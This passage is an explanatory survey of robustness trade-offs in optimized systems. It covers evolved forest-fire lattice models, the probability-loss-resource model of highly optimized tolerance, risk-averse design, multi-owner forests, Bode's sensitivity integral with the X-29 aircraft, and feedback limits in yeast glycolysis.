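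The forests come in two types that differ only in how the program measures their fitness. The fitness of a "hare" is the number of trees it has left after a single spark, which lands on the same site for every hare in that generation. The fitness of a "tortoise" is its average yield over all possible sparks. Each type also has a protected niche, so its 50 fittest members always survive.

Within 1,500 generations, both types evolved from random scatter into dense cells with sharp barriers between them, much like designed forests. Cell sizes were similar from run to run, but the barriers were in different places. The tortoises kept a diagonal firebreak towards the lower right, where sparks were rare, but the hares lost theirs because in most generations no spark fell there and a forest with more trees won.

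For long periods this made the hares fitter, and they filled nearly all the places outside the tortoises' niche. Eventually a spark fell in the lower right. A hare with trees on 90 per cent of its sites dies if it loses more than half the grid in one fire. By then nearly all the hares had the same unprotected stand of trees, and their population collapsed to the 50 in the niche. The survivors of both types then doubled in number every generation, with the tortoises ahead at first, until space ran out and competition resumed. The hares pushed the tortoises back into their niche, and the cycle repeated.

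The environment, including the probabilities of the sparks, had not changed, so the fatal spark had been possible from the start. The hares had adapted to their recent experience, which was too short to include such a spark.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the protected niches, one type took over within about ten generations, and luck mostly determined which. Tortoises survived indefinitely after taking over, but hares evolved faster and grew denser until a rare spark killed them all.

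The rules do favour the tortoises, since the program scores them by an average that one unlucky spark cannot pull below 0.4. Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing them with forests that faced single sparks, as the hares did, but mutated more slowly. The results were similar, though these forests took longer to develop their barriers. This suggests that the speed of adaptation matters as well as the measure of fitness. A lineage that mutates slowly is less likely to lose an unused firebreak before the next rare spark.

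In a longer run with 64-by-64 forests, the tortoises' losses had a power-law tail. The hares' tail was heavier, with a bump where very large losses, all nearly the same size, were far more common than the rate of smaller ones would suggest. A forest optimized for the full range of sparks thus had fewer large losses than one that adapted only to the latest sparks.

These results bear on the claim, made by some supporters of SOC, that evolution drives living systems to a critical point. When Zhou and colleagues started with random forests at the critical density, the forests evolved away from it. They would settle there only if each offspring inherited nothing but its parent's density and had its trees scattered afresh, which is an unrealistic model of heredity.

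Zhou and colleagues also draw a parallel with mass extinctions. Every spark in the model is equally strong, so the most destructive ones are those that fall where sparks are rare. They suggest that, similarly, life on the Earth's surface could become vulnerable to large meteor impacts only after these had become rare, while microbes deep underground would be barely affected. This is speculation based on a model in which organisms only compete for space and burn.

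*Evolutionary dynamics and highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2005) presented a later version that replaced the hares and tortoises with organisms that could migrate between two habitats. Generalists, with firebreaks across the whole grid, evolved in the habitat where sparks fell evenly. In the other habitat, sparks were concentrated in one area, and specialists evolved with firebreaks only there. The specialists outcompeted any generalists that arrived, until a rare spark wiped the specialists out. Generalists then moved in and survived, but selection favoured descendants that replaced unused firebreaks with trees. Over time these descendants became specialists too, and the next rare spark could wipe them out.

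## Dividing limited protection between common and rare events

In the lattice forest, protection needs almost no land once the grid is large. On a grid 10,000 sites wide, firebreaks every 100 sites take up about 2 per cent of the land, and a fire then burns only a ten-thousandth of the forest, wherever the spark lands. Manning, Carlson and Doyle (2005), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, regard such easy protection as a flaw in the model, because real firebreaks cost money to cut and maintain.

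In the probability-loss-resource (PLR) model, the designer instead has a fixed amount of resources. The model also has no grid, so it is simple enough to solve exactly. *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) introduced it as the simplest example of highly optimized tolerance (HOT).

### A fixed budget

The model starts from a list of possible events, such as fires in different districts. Event *i* has probability *p*<sub>i</sub>. The designer spends *r*<sub>i</sub> on limiting it, and the event then causes a loss *l*<sub>i</sub>. The designer knows the probabilities and wants the lowest average loss that the budget *R* allows:

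minimize Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>*l*<sub>i</sub>, with Σ *r*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *R*

Spending more on an event makes it less harmful, according to the formula

*l* = (*c*/β)(*r*<sup>−β</sup> − 1)

Here *c* sets the scale of the losses, and β determines how steeply they rise as protection decreases. The loss is zero when *r* is 1, so no event needs more than that.

If the designer could lower the average loss by moving a little money from one event to another, the division would not yet be the best one. At the best division, a little extra money must therefore do equal good wherever it goes. Extra spending on event *i* lowers the average loss at the rate

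*p*<sub>i</sub> × *c* *r*<sub>i</sub><sup>−(1+β)</sup>

which is the probability of the event times the rate at which its loss falls. For this to be equal across all events, spending must follow the rule

*r*<sub>i</sub> ∝ *p*<sub>i</sub><sup>1/(1+β)</sup>

and the designer scales these amounts so that they add up to *R*. When β is above zero, the power 1/(1+β) is less than 1, so spending rises with probability but less than in proportion. With β = 1, an event 100 times as likely as another gets only 10 times as much protection. The rare event gets less money in total but more for each time it happens.

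Putting this rule back into the loss formula shows that large losses vary as *p*<sup>−β/(1+β)</sup>, so the rarer the event, the larger the loss. Turned round, the probability of an event of size *l* falls as *l*<sup>−(1+1/β)</sup>. Adding up the probabilities of all events of at least that size takes 1 off the exponent, provided that the events cover the range of sizes densely. The result is a power law with

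α = 1/β

As in the lattice forest, the probabilities must differ but do not have to follow a power law. The formula for losses is already a power law, however, so part of the power law in the result comes from the assumptions. The model is more convincing when there is a good reason for that formula, which in some cases comes from geometry.

### Three events and one budget

Suppose there are three kinds of event, and β, *c* and *R* all equal 1. The loss formula then becomes *l* = 1/*r* − 1. The table compares three ways of dividing the budget. In the last column, the probabilities have changed to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 after the designer has divided the budget.

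| How the designer divides the budget | Loss from the common event (*p* = 0.9) | Loss from the uncommon event (*p* = 0.09) | Loss from the rare event (*p* = 0.01) | Average loss | Average loss after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To minimize the average loss | 0.42 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 0.82 | 3.14 |
| Equally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| To minimize the average of (1 + *l*)² | 0.69 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 0.92 | 2.06 |

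The tuned design in the first row puts 70 per cent of the budget into the common event, 22 per cent into the uncommon one and 7 per cent into the rare one. Compared with the equal split, its average loss is less than half as large, but the rare event does six times as much damage.

When the rare event becomes 20 times as common, the tuned design does worse than the equal split. Its average loss is 3.14, and about four-fifths of that comes from the rare event, against which it has only thin protection. A design tuned to the new probabilities would have an average loss of 1.56.

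However, if probability shifts from the common event to the rare one, the tuned design still outperforms the equal split until the rare event is nearly 11 times as likely as the designer thought. If the common event becomes even more common, the tuned design does better than before. Doyle and Carlson therefore see errors in the small probabilities as the dangerous ones, because those events have little protection. The resulting loss can approach the size of the largest event, so a more finely tuned design performs better but may also carry more risk.

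Doyle and Carlson separately mention hazards that a system was not designed to handle, such as a new virus or an invasive species, against which existing protection may do nothing. The PLR model cannot represent these hazards, because every event in it has a known probability and causes a loss that more resources would reduce.

### Firebreaks and code words

For a forest, β equals 2 because firebreaks are lines, while the patches they enclose are areas. If a forester doubles the number of evenly spaced firebreaks in each direction, the total length of firebreak doubles, but each patch shrinks to a quarter of its former area. The loss therefore varies as *r*<sup>−2</sup>. In one dimension, as when an editor cuts a long document into separate files, doubling the number of cuts only halves the length of each piece, so the loss varies as *r*<sup>−1</sup>. In general, a barrier has one dimension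 fewer than the region it divides, and β equals the dimension *d* of the region. This argument assumes that events spread until they meet a barrier and that the barriers are thin.

The case β = 0 is data compression, the problem from which Doyle and Carlson generalized their model. A code replaces each symbol in a message with a string of 0s and 1s, and the "loss" is the length of that string. The limited resource is the supply of short strings. If the string 0 stands for one symbol, no other code word may begin with 0, because a reader could not then tell where a word ended. A one-digit word therefore uses half of all possible strings, a two-digit word uses a quarter, and so on. These shares cannot total more than 1, a limit known as Kraft's inequality. A word that uses a share *r* has length −log<sub>2</sub> *r*, and the PLR formula becomes a logarithm of this form as β approaches zero.

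The best code gives each symbol a share equal to its probability. Four symbols with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ can have the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111. The average length is 1.75 digits, compared with 2 if every word had two digits. This minimum average length is the entropy of the source, a measure Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Halving a symbol's probability adds only one digit to its code word, so the lengths have an exponential tail rather than a heavy one.

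The table shows how the best design treats an event that is 100 times rarer than another. The losses for β = 1 and β = 2 are approximations that hold when both losses are large.

| β | Example | Protection for the rarer event | Loss from the rarer event | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Code words | 1/100 as much | 6.6 digits more | None (exponential tail) |
| 1 | A document cut into files | 1/10 as much | 10 times as large | 1 |
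| 2 | A forest cut by firebreaks | About 1/5 as much | 22 times as large | ½ |

As β rises, the designer gives relatively more protection to the rare event but still loses more when it happens, because losses rise so steeply when protection is low.

HOT therefore predicts heavier tails in systems of higher dimension. Percolation and the standard models of self-organized criticality (SOC) show the opposite trend, with steeper power laws in higher dimensions. Researchers can therefore compare the two theories without relying on one exact exponent. However, the relevant dimension may differ from the physical one. If a web designer links every file on a site to every other, the number of links grows as the square of the number of files. Doyle and Carlson show that if links are the scarce resource, β is then ½, so α is 2. This freedom in choosing the dimension makes HOT more widely applicable,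 but also easier to fit to data after the fact.

The code is also an example of a system that is fragile without having a heavy tail. If the frequencies of the four symbols reverse, so that the two with the shortest words become the two rarest, the average length rises from 1.75 digits to about 2.6. That is worse than the untuned code, just as the tuned budget did worse than the equal split. But here the damage is small, because no code word is longer than three digits.

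### Designers who want to avoid large losses

A designer who minimizes the average loss treats one loss of 100 as no worse than a hundred losses of 1, an attitude economists call risk neutrality. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) argue that HOT produces power laws only if the designer is risk-neutral, and that many designers are not.

They compare the HOT designer to a gambler who maximizes expected winnings. Suppose a bet doubles the stake 60 per cent of the time and loses it otherwise. Staking everything on every round gives the highest expected fortune, which after 20 rounds is 38 times the starting sum, but only about one gambler in 27,000 still has any money by then. Holding some money back each round can avoid ruin but lowers the expected return.

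Newman and colleagues call the equivalent in design COLD, for constrained optimization with limited deviations. Their designer maximizes the average of a utility function instead of the yield. If a fire burns a share *s* of the forest, the utility is

*u* = (1 − *s*)<sup>a</sup>/*a*

With *a* = 1, this is the same as minimizing the average loss, so the design is HOT. As *a* falls, the designer becomes more averse to risk. At *a* = −5, the designer gives a fire that burns half the forest about 45 times as much weight as one that burns a tenth of it, compared with five times as much for a risk-neutral designer. When *a* is below zero, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad.

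Small fires in a COLD forest still follow the HOT power law, but large ones are much rarer than it predicts. At *a* = −5, the power law holds over only about a fifth of the range of sizes. When *a* is negative, the chance of a fire falls to zero as its size approaches that of the whole forest.

More cautious designs reduce the average yield surprisingly little in the lattice forest. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites with a Gaussian distribution of sparks, Newman and colleagues found an average yield of 0.904 for the HOT design, 0.900 for *a* = −3 and 0.888 for *a* = −5. The most cautious of these designs falls short of a perfect yield of 1 by about a sixth more than the HOT design does. They warn that the loss could be larger in other models, including the PLR model.

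In the three-event example, a cautious designer might minimize the average of (1 + *l*)², as in the last row of the table. This moves money from the common event to the other two. The average loss rises by an eighth, from 0.82 to 0.92, while the loss from the rare event falls by almost half. After the probabilities change, the average loss is 2.06, nearly as low as with the equal split.

Newman and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that COLD designs cope better with design flaws and with changes in where sparks fall. They reason that the largest patches in a COLD forest are smaller, so if a gap in a firebreak joins two patches, the combined patch is smaller too. They add that Carlson and Doyle made a similar conjecture in 1999.

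The three-event example supports the part about changed probabilities, at least when the rare event becomes more common. If the common event's probability rises to 0.99 and the other two events become ten times rarer, the cautious design has a higher average loss than the tuned one, 0.71 against 0.46. Either design can also do worse when protection is flawed. If half of the protection against the common event fails, the average loss rises to 2.10 in the tuned design and 2.44 in the cautious one, which had less of that protection. Caution helps most when the flaw or the surprise involves rare events.

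The claim that a power law requires risk neutrality is also too strong. Marković and Gros work through the case in which the designer minimizes the average of the loss raised to some power γ. A γ above 1 means that large losses count more than in proportion, which is a form of risk aversion. The probability of an event of a given size then falls as

*l*<sup>−(γ+1/β)</sup>

so raising γ from 1 to 2 makes the tail steeper without cutting it off. The cautious row of the table is roughly a case of this kind. To cut the tail off, the designer's dislike of a loss must grow much faster as the loss approaches some limit, as it does in the COLD utility function when *a* is negative.

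Carlson and Doyle do not really dispute the main point. In their 1999 abstract, they already attribute power laws to trade-offs between yield, the cost of resources and "tolerance to risks". With Manning, they accept that weighting large events heavily in the cost function can truncate the power law. If events above a certain size carry a large penalty, the designer moves resources towards preventing them and accepts more small events and a higher average loss. They add that a different cost function gives a power law in the cost of events, but not necessarily in their raw sizes. Newman and colleagues likewise find a power-law tail in their model's utilities but not in its fire sizes.

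It is unclear how often real systems come from a risk-neutral process. Newman and colleagues suggest that natural selection might maximize yield, since it cannot respond to disasters before they happen, but that over a long enough time it might favour COLD designs because they survive rare events better. Among human designers, an insurer or an aircraft manufacturer has strong reasons to avoid a single ruinous loss, whereas someone who lays out a website may care only about the average download. A heavy tail in the failures of an engineered system is therefore some evidence that nobody gave extra weight to the largest failures, or that reducing them further was too expensive.

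### Two formulas for the exponent

Newman and colleagues also derived an exponent that differs from that of the PLR model. They treated the forest as a continuous surface on which the size of the patches varies smoothly from place to place, and gave firebreaks a fixed cost per unit of length. Their result is

α = 1 + 1/*d*

compared with 1/*d* in the PLR model. For a two-dimensional forest, this means 3/2 instead of 1/2, and so far fewer enormous fires. The lower figure is also the one that fits records of real fires.

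Newman and colleagues' simulations supported the new formula, with exponents close to the predicted 2 on a strip of 10,000 sites and 3/2 on a 128 by 128 grid. Carlson and Doyle had earlier found an exponent of about 1 in two-dimensional simulations, which matches neither formula. Newman and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy, but suggested that the earlier simulations might have produced too few data points.

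Both calculations divide protection in the same way, with losses that vary as *p*<sup>−d/(1+d)</sup>, but they count events differently. In the continuous forest, *p* is the chance of a spark per unit of area. For a Gaussian distribution on a plane, the chance that a spark lands where the density is below *p* is proportional to *p*. The share of fires of size *l* or more therefore falls in proportion to *p*, which gives an exponent of 1 + 1/*d*. In the PLR model, *p* is the probability of events per unit of size. The share of events above a given size is the sum of these probabilities over all larger sizes, which lowers the exponent by 1, to 1/*d*.

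The three-event example happens to behave like the continuous forest. Each step from one event to the next makes 1 + *l* about three times as large, while the share of events at least that large falls tenfold. This gives an exponent of about 2, rather than the α = 1 expected when β = 1, because the example has only one event in each range of sizes. To get an exponent of 1, it would need many more events with losses in between.

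Manning and colleagues explain the difference with a third model, which has both exponents. The forest in this "cuts model" is a line, and the designer places a fixed number of cuts along it. Sparks become exponentially rarer with distance from one end. To make the model solvable, they changed the cost function slightly, multiplying the length of each segment by the chance of a spark in that segment or any later one. The changed function would suit a document split into files that readers have to download in order. They show that the usual cost function leads to the same exponents as the changed one for very small and very large events.

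If the unit of length is the distance over which sparks become about 2.7 times rarer, each segment determines the next one by the rule

next length = e<sup>l</sup> − 1

After a segment of length 0.1, the next three have lengths of about 0.105, 0.111 and 0.117. Because the cuts are so close together, fire sizes change almost smoothly along the line, and the chance of a spark is nearly the same at both ends of a segment. The continuous forest is therefore a good approximation, and the exponent approaches 2, the value of 1 + 1/*d* in one dimension.

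Starting from a segment of length 1, the next three have lengths of about 1.7, 4.6 and 96, and the one after that would be about 10<sup>41</sup> long. The cuts here are so sparse that a single segment begins where sparks are still possible and ends where they practically never fall, so a smooth approximation no longer works. The exponent approaches 1, the PLR value of 1/*d*. If sparks become rarer more slowly, following a power law, the exponent is between 1 and 2 for small events but remains 1 for large ones.

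So both formulas can be right, one for small events where protection is plentiful and the other for large events where it is scarce. A single optimized system can also have different exponents at different sizes. At a critical point, by contrast, the same pattern repeats at every scale, so one exponent applies to all sizes.

This explains the disagreement between the formulas well, but it is less clear what to expect from real data. In the sparse range, the lengths grow so quickly that a single line has too few large segments to show a clear power law. Manning and colleagues filled in the tail by combining many lines with slightly different starting points. They suggest that real data are similar because records of fires or web downloads pool many systems that people have optimized separately. The exponent of 1/*d* would then describe the pooled data and not necessarily any one forest or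 website. They had not yet worked out a full theory of such mixtures. They also solved the cuts model only in one dimension, and extending it to two would require restricting the layout, for instance to a rectangular grid.

They knew of no clear real-world example of the steeper exponent. One possible reason is that people seldom keep records of small fires, short outages or small downloads. Another is that nobody may bother to optimize where resources are abundant.

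### Many owners

The PLR model has a single designer who wants the best result for the whole system, but most large systems have many owners who each protect only their own part, as in the divided forest of Vorobeychik and colleagues.

Their model divides a grid of 128 by 128 sites into equal square plots, each with its own owner. The number of owners ranges from one to 16,384, which is one per site. Lightning strikes most often near the upper left corner. Each owner tries to maximize the number of surviving trees on their own plot minus the cost of planting, and ignores everyone else's trees. The simulation starts with bare ground and cycles through the owners many times, letting most of them replant in response to what the others have done. It ends close to a Nash equilibrium, a layout in which no owner could gain by changing only their own plot.

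A strip of forest shows why this can go wrong. Suppose it has 10,000 sites, lightning is equally likely to strike each one, and planting a tree costs half as much as a surviving tree is worth. By the formulas of Vorobeychik and colleagues, a single owner would plant stands about 70 trees long, separated by single empty sites. With 10,000 owners, one per site, each plants if their own tree has at least an even chance of surviving, and ignores the added danger to others' trees. The stands end up about 2,500 to 5,000 trees long. At the upper end, expected losses and planting costs together equal the forest's entire value.

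On the full grid, when trees cost nothing to plant, the total yield falls only slightly as the number of owners rises, until there are 256. It then drops steeply and is close to zero with 4,096 owners, who each have a two-by-two plot. With one owner per site, everyone plants, and the first lightning strike burns the entire forest. The decline is less severe when planting is expensive, because owners have another reason to leave land empty.

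The density of trees falls as the number of owners rises to about 1,024, even though each owner ignores the risk to the others and so might be expected to plant more. An owner in the lower right of the grid, where fires rarely start, cannot rely on distant neighbours to contain their fires, so the owner benefits from clearing a strip of land around the plot. Neighbours often end up sharing these firebreaks without having arranged it.

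The firebreaks therefore spread out across the grid. With one owner they cluster where lightning is common, but with as few as 16 owners their positions are almost unrelated to where it strikes. This makes the forest less fragile to changes in the lightning. When Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the centre of the lightning to random places without letting anyone replant, forests with 16 to 1,024 owners suffered much less on average than the forest with a single owner. Those towards the lower end of this range were also nearly as productive as the single-owner forest under the original lightning.

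These owners protect places where lightning rarely strikes because they do not trust their neighbours, not because they expect the pattern of strikes to change. The effect resembles the equal split of the budget in the three-event example, but average performance suffers much less. It depends on each owner having enough land to make a firebreak worthwhile. On plots of two sites by two, firebreaks are worthwhile only for owners near the upper left corner, so they cluster there again.

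However, large fires became more common as the number of owners grew. In every setting that Vorobeychik and colleagues tried, the tail of the distribution grew heavier, and the size that only one fire in ten exceeds rose steadily. With many owners, the distribution also curves away from a power law, so it resembles neither HOT nor SOC. A forest with a moderate number of owners can thus have more large fires than a centrally planned one when lightning follows the expected distribution, but lose less when that distribution shifts.

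The owners' layouts in the simulations are approximate solutions, because there are far too many possible layouts to search. All the plots are squares of equal size, and the owners cannot make agreements, pay one another for firebreaks or sue over a fire that spreads, though real landowners often can.

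## Theorems from control engineering on what robustness costs

In the PLR model, rare events get little protection because resources are limited, so a designer with enough resources could protect against everything. Control engineers have proved that some trade-offs remain no matter how many resources a designer puts into the controller. These trade-offs arise because a controller that reacts to a disturbance always reacts a little late.

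### Feedback and the sensitivity function

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and acts to reduce any deviation from what it should be doing. Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, describes how Harold Black of Bell Labs used the idea in 1927 to steady the amplifiers on long-distance telephone lines. Their vacuum tubes drifted so much that someone had to readjust them every hour. Black fed part of the output back into the input with its sign reversed. If the bare amplifier multiplies a signal by *A*, and a share β of the output returns, the overall gain is

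*A*/(1 + *A*β)

With *A* at 100,000 and β at 0.1, the gain is 9.999. If the tubes weaken and *A* falls by half, the gain drops only to 9.998. But if β rises by 10 per cent, the gain drops by about 9 per cent. Feedback has moved the sensitivity from the tubes to the resistors that set β, which helps because precise resistors are easy to make.

Disturbances that change over time are harder to control. Engineers treat them as mixtures of slow and fast oscillations, and calculate for each frequency the factor by which feedback shrinks or amplifies the disturbance. This factor is the size of the sensitivity function,

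*S* = 1/(1 + *L*)

where *L* is the factor by which a signal changes on one trip round the feedback loop. Without feedback, *L* is 0 and *S* is 1. If *L* is 9, feedback cuts the disturbance to a tenth.

Every sensor, computer and motor takes time to respond, so *L* depends on frequency. If a disturbance oscillates fast enough, the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes in the same direction as the disturbance. *L* is then negative. At −0.5, *S* is 2, so the controller doubles the disturbance. At −1, *S* is infinite and the loop oscillates without any disturbance at all. (In general *L* is a complex number, which records both the size and the timing of the returning signal.)

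### Bode's integral

Hendrik Bode, also of Bell Labs, showed in the 1940s that for a stable system the reductions and amplifications balance:

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> ln |*S*(ω)| dω = 0

Here ω is the frequency in radians per second, and 1 rad/s is about one cycle every six seconds. ln |*S*| is negative at frequencies where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and on a graph the area below zero equals the area above it. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down at some frequencies makes it rise at others.

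The theorem applies to a linear system, in which a disturbance twice as large has twice the effect, with one measured output and one control input. The system's properties must not change over time. The system must be stable with and without feedback, and the controller must be stable on its own. The loop gain *L* must fall off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. If it fell off only as 1/ω, feedback could reduce disturbances at every frequency, but the hardware would have to maintain that exact falloff for arbitrarily fast signals.

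If the uncontrolled system is unstable, a small deviation grows as *e*<sup>pt</sup>, where *p* is the growth rate. Feedback can still stabilize the system, but the integral then equals π times the sum of the growth rates instead of zero, so there must be more amplification than reduction.

Suppose a controller cuts disturbances tenfold over a band 1 rad/s wide. This reduction has an area of ln 10, or about 2.3, which an equal area of amplification must offset. The table shows how large the amplification is if the designer spreads it evenly over 10 rad/s or over 1 rad/s, assuming the controller has no effect at other frequencies.

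| Reduction over a 1 rad/s band | Amplification spread over 10 rad/s | Amplification squeezed into 1 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, stable system | 1.26 | 10 |
| Hundredfold, stable system | 1.58 | 100 |
| Tenfold, unstable system with *p* = 1 per second | 1.72 | 231 |

A designer would prefer to spread the amplification thinly over a wide range of frequencies. In a 1989 lecture published as *Respect the Unstable*, Gunter Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell, explained what limits this. The loop would have to behave in a precisely known way over the whole range, and real hardware does so only up to some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth. Nearly all the reduction and amplification has to fit below that frequency. Stein proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt", because a designer can move it around like a ditch digger but never get rid of it.

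### An aircraft that was almost too unstable to fly

Stein's main example is the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers deliberately made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down against the lift of the wings, which wastes lift and adds weight. But the point at which lift acts moves forward at lower speeds, so the X-29 became highly unstable below the speed of sound. Without control, any pitching motion could grow at a rate of 6 per second, doubling in about 0.12 seconds.

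The available bandwidth was about 40 rad/s. Above that, the fuselage began to bend in ways that were hard to predict, and the flight computers could not sample fast enough to pass signals accurately. The designers wanted good control up to about 3 rad/s. Applying Bode's integral to the flattest curve that meets these requirements gives a smallest possible peak of

exp[(π × 6 + 3)/40]

or about 1.7, close to the 1.75 that Stein reports. Nearly all of this comes from the instability. A stable aircraft with the same hardware and the same 3 rad/s of good control could have had a peak of 1.08.

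Phase margin measures how much extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Military rules required a margin of 45 degrees, but Stein's near-ideal design reached only 35. Several teams had used advanced design software, which obscured the limit until late in the project. No one ever found an acceptable controller, and the X-29 flew under an exemption. It completed 374 test flights without incident, but it could tolerate less error than the rules demanded, and the pilot depended completely on the controller. The X-29 therefore carried three digital control channels and three simpler analogue ones as backup.

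### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

The aircraft and its hardware set the limit on the X-29, but an optimal controller can also be fragile when a more robust one is available. By the late 1970s, engineers knew that a controller which minimizes average error and effort has a generous safety margin if it can measure the system's full state. For example, it remains stable if its actuator is twice as strong as expected. The LQG controller is the version for the more realistic case in which some quantities must be estimated from noisy measurements.

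Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed by a counterexample that the guarantee then disappears. He took an unstable system with two state variables, one input and one measurement, and worked out its optimal controller. He then multiplied the strength of the actuator by a factor *m* that the controller did not know about. The system can be stable only if

*m* < 1 + 1/(*df*)

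where *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ) and *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). Here σ is the strength of the random disturbances that the designer assumes, and *q* is the weight placed on accuracy rather than on saving effort.

When σ and *q* are both 1, an actuator 6 per cent too strong makes the system unstable. When both are 10,000, 0.01 per cent is enough, and the margin approaches zero as the values increase further. Engineers had often thought that raising these settings made a controller less sensitive.

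An LQG controller can still be robust, but Doyle concluded that designers must test the margins of each design. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the estimator. This would give up some performance under the assumed conditions to gain robustness, much as a COLD design gives up some average yield.

Later methods included robustness in the design goal, but the designer had to specify which kind. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal*, give examples of controllers from several of these methods that become unstable after vanishingly small changes to their own coefficients. A controller can therefore tolerate errors in the model of the machine but not in its own coefficients.

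### Sugar metabolism in yeast

Cells have to control an unstable process too. In glycolysis, they break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that supplies most of their energy. The first steps use two molecules of ATP and later steps produce four, so a cell that speeds up the process loses ATP before it gains any. In some yeast experiments, the concentrations of the chemicals involved rise and fall regularly, and biologists have debated since the 1960s whether this has a purpose.

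Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, argue that it is a side effect of a trade-off between robustness and efficiency. In their model, ATP inhibits an early enzyme with strength *h*, so a surplus of ATP slows production. When a cell's demand for ATP changes, its ATP level settles at a new value. The size of this error, per unit of change in demand, is

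1/(*h* − *a*)

where *a* measures how strongly ATP drives the first reaction. Stronger feedback makes the error smaller, but the system is stable only if

0 < *h* − *a* < [*k* + *g*(1 + *q*)]/*q*

Here *k* is the rate of the later reactions, *g* is the strength of a second feedback loop that acts on a later enzyme, and *q* is now the amount of ATP invested at the start. Together the two formulas give a minimum error of *q*/[*k* + *g*(1 + *q*)]. To lower it, a cell needs more or better enzymes, which take energy and materials to make.

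With *q* = 1, *a* = 1, *k* = 3 and no second loop, raising *h* from 2 to 3 halves the error. Raising *h* to 4 would cut the error to a third of its value at *h* = 2, but the system is then at the limit of stability and the ATP level oscillates indefinitely. Adding a second loop with *g* = 1 makes the system stable at *h* = 4.

These formulas assume a simple controller whose strength is constant. Chandra and colleagues also prove a limit for any linear controller, however complex, that acts on the early enzyme. The peak of the sensitivity function must be at least

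(*z* + *p*)/|*z* − *p*|

where *p* is again the growth rate of the instability, and *z* equals *k*/*q*. For the example without a second loop, the minimum peak is 1.55. Cutting *k* to 1 raises it to 2.41, while adding the second loop at the original *k* lowers it to 1.37. They also derive a stricter version of Bode's integral in which frequencies well above *z* count for little, so the cell cannot spread the amplification thinly over high frequencies. *Fundamental limitations of sensitivity metrics for anomaly impact analysis in LTI systems* (2025) gives a bound of the same form for systems with several unstable modes. Each mode contributes a factor and the factors multiply, so two modes that would each force a peak of 2 together force a peak of 4.

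To test the model, Chandra and colleagues created conditions that should bring yeast closer to the limit. They grew cells on ethanol, which lowered the levels of some of the later enzymes, then starved the cells briefly and gave them glucose without oxygen. Some of the cells oscillated before settling down, with a period close to the 36 seconds known from dense suspensions of yeast, while cells grown on glucose did not oscillate. This supports the prediction about when oscillations should appear, but the experiment did not directly test the trade-off because it did not measure the minimum error or the minimum peak.

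Chandra and colleagues saw no sustained oscillations in single cells and took this as a sign of the intact cell's robustness. Dodd and Kralj later observed them after giving glucose to starved cells, as reported in *Live Cell Imaging Reveals pH Oscillations in Saccharomyces cerevisiae During Metabolic Transitions* (2017). The cells that oscillated budded more slowly. That would make sense if oscillation were harmful, though poor health could also have caused both the oscillation and the slow growth. However, *Modelling chronotaxicity of cellular energy metabolism* (2016) cites evidence that oscillations help cells keep a high ratio of ATP to its spent form, ADP. The theory shows that glycolytic oscillations could exist without a function, but it cannot rule out that cells benefit from them.

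### Is fragility conserved?

Csete and Doyle call Bode's integral a "conservation of fragility" law. They define fragility as the logarithm of |*S*| and say that the net amount is conserved "in this sense". Without that qualification, the phrase wrongly suggests that every gain in robustness creates an equal amount of fragility elsewhere.

Equal areas on a logarithmic graph can represent different amounts of harm. Suppose the disturbances in the earlier tenfold example have 100 units of power in the band where feedback reduces them and 1 unit in the 10 rad/s band where it amplifies them. Power changes with the square of |*S*|, so feedback cuts the total from 101 units to 2.6, even though the system's net "fragility" is unchanged. If the disturbances swap bands, feedback raises the total from 101 to about 159. As in the optimized forest, how well the design performs depends on how well the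 designer knows where disturbances will occur.

Khammash describes another example from yeast, an experiment in which researchers repeatedly raised and lowered the saltiness of the cells' surroundings. Yeast copes well with a steady rise, which occurs in nature, but its growth almost stopped when the salt level rose and fell at one particular frequency. That pattern is rare in nature, so this weakness probably does wild yeast little harm.

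The total is also fixed only for a given system being controlled, and a designer may be able to change that system. Khammash's example is a car that steers with its rear wheels. When the driver turns the wheel, the car first moves slightly the wrong way, as the yeast cell does when it uses ATP to make ATP. No controller can remove this handicap, but steering with the front wheels does. A less unstable airframe would likewise have made the X-29 easier to control, but it would have sacrificed some of the efficiency its designers wanted.

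In Bode's integral, "frequency" means how fast a disturbance oscillates, not how often disturbances occur. A once-in-a-century flood may rise slowly enough for a controller to handle easily, while a daily vibration may fall in the range that the controller amplifies. The integral contains no probabilities or distribution of event sizes, so it does not explain heavy tails or show that protecting against common events must make rare ones worse. The PLR model connects common and rare events, but only by assuming that they share a limited resource.

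The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when a large disturbance pushes a system beyond its linear range. In Stein's simulations of the X-29, the aircraft overshot widely in response to small commands but stayed under control. Slightly larger commands required its control surfaces to move faster than they could, and the aircraft went out of control. Stein reports that the Swedish Gripen fighter, also unstable by design, crashed in 1989 because of unstable oscillations of this kind, and that a redesigned version had another accident with similar causes in 1993. These sudden failures resemble robust-yet-fragile behaviour more closely than the smooth trade-off in Bode's integral does. Chandra and colleagues say that similar limits exist for nonlinear systems, but that many questions about them remain open.

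### Faster and more varied components

Faster hardware eases the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Doubling the X-29's available bandwidth from 40 to 80 rad/s would have lowered its smallest possible peak from about 1.7 to 1.3. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate of the instability, which for the X-29 meant 60 rad/s.

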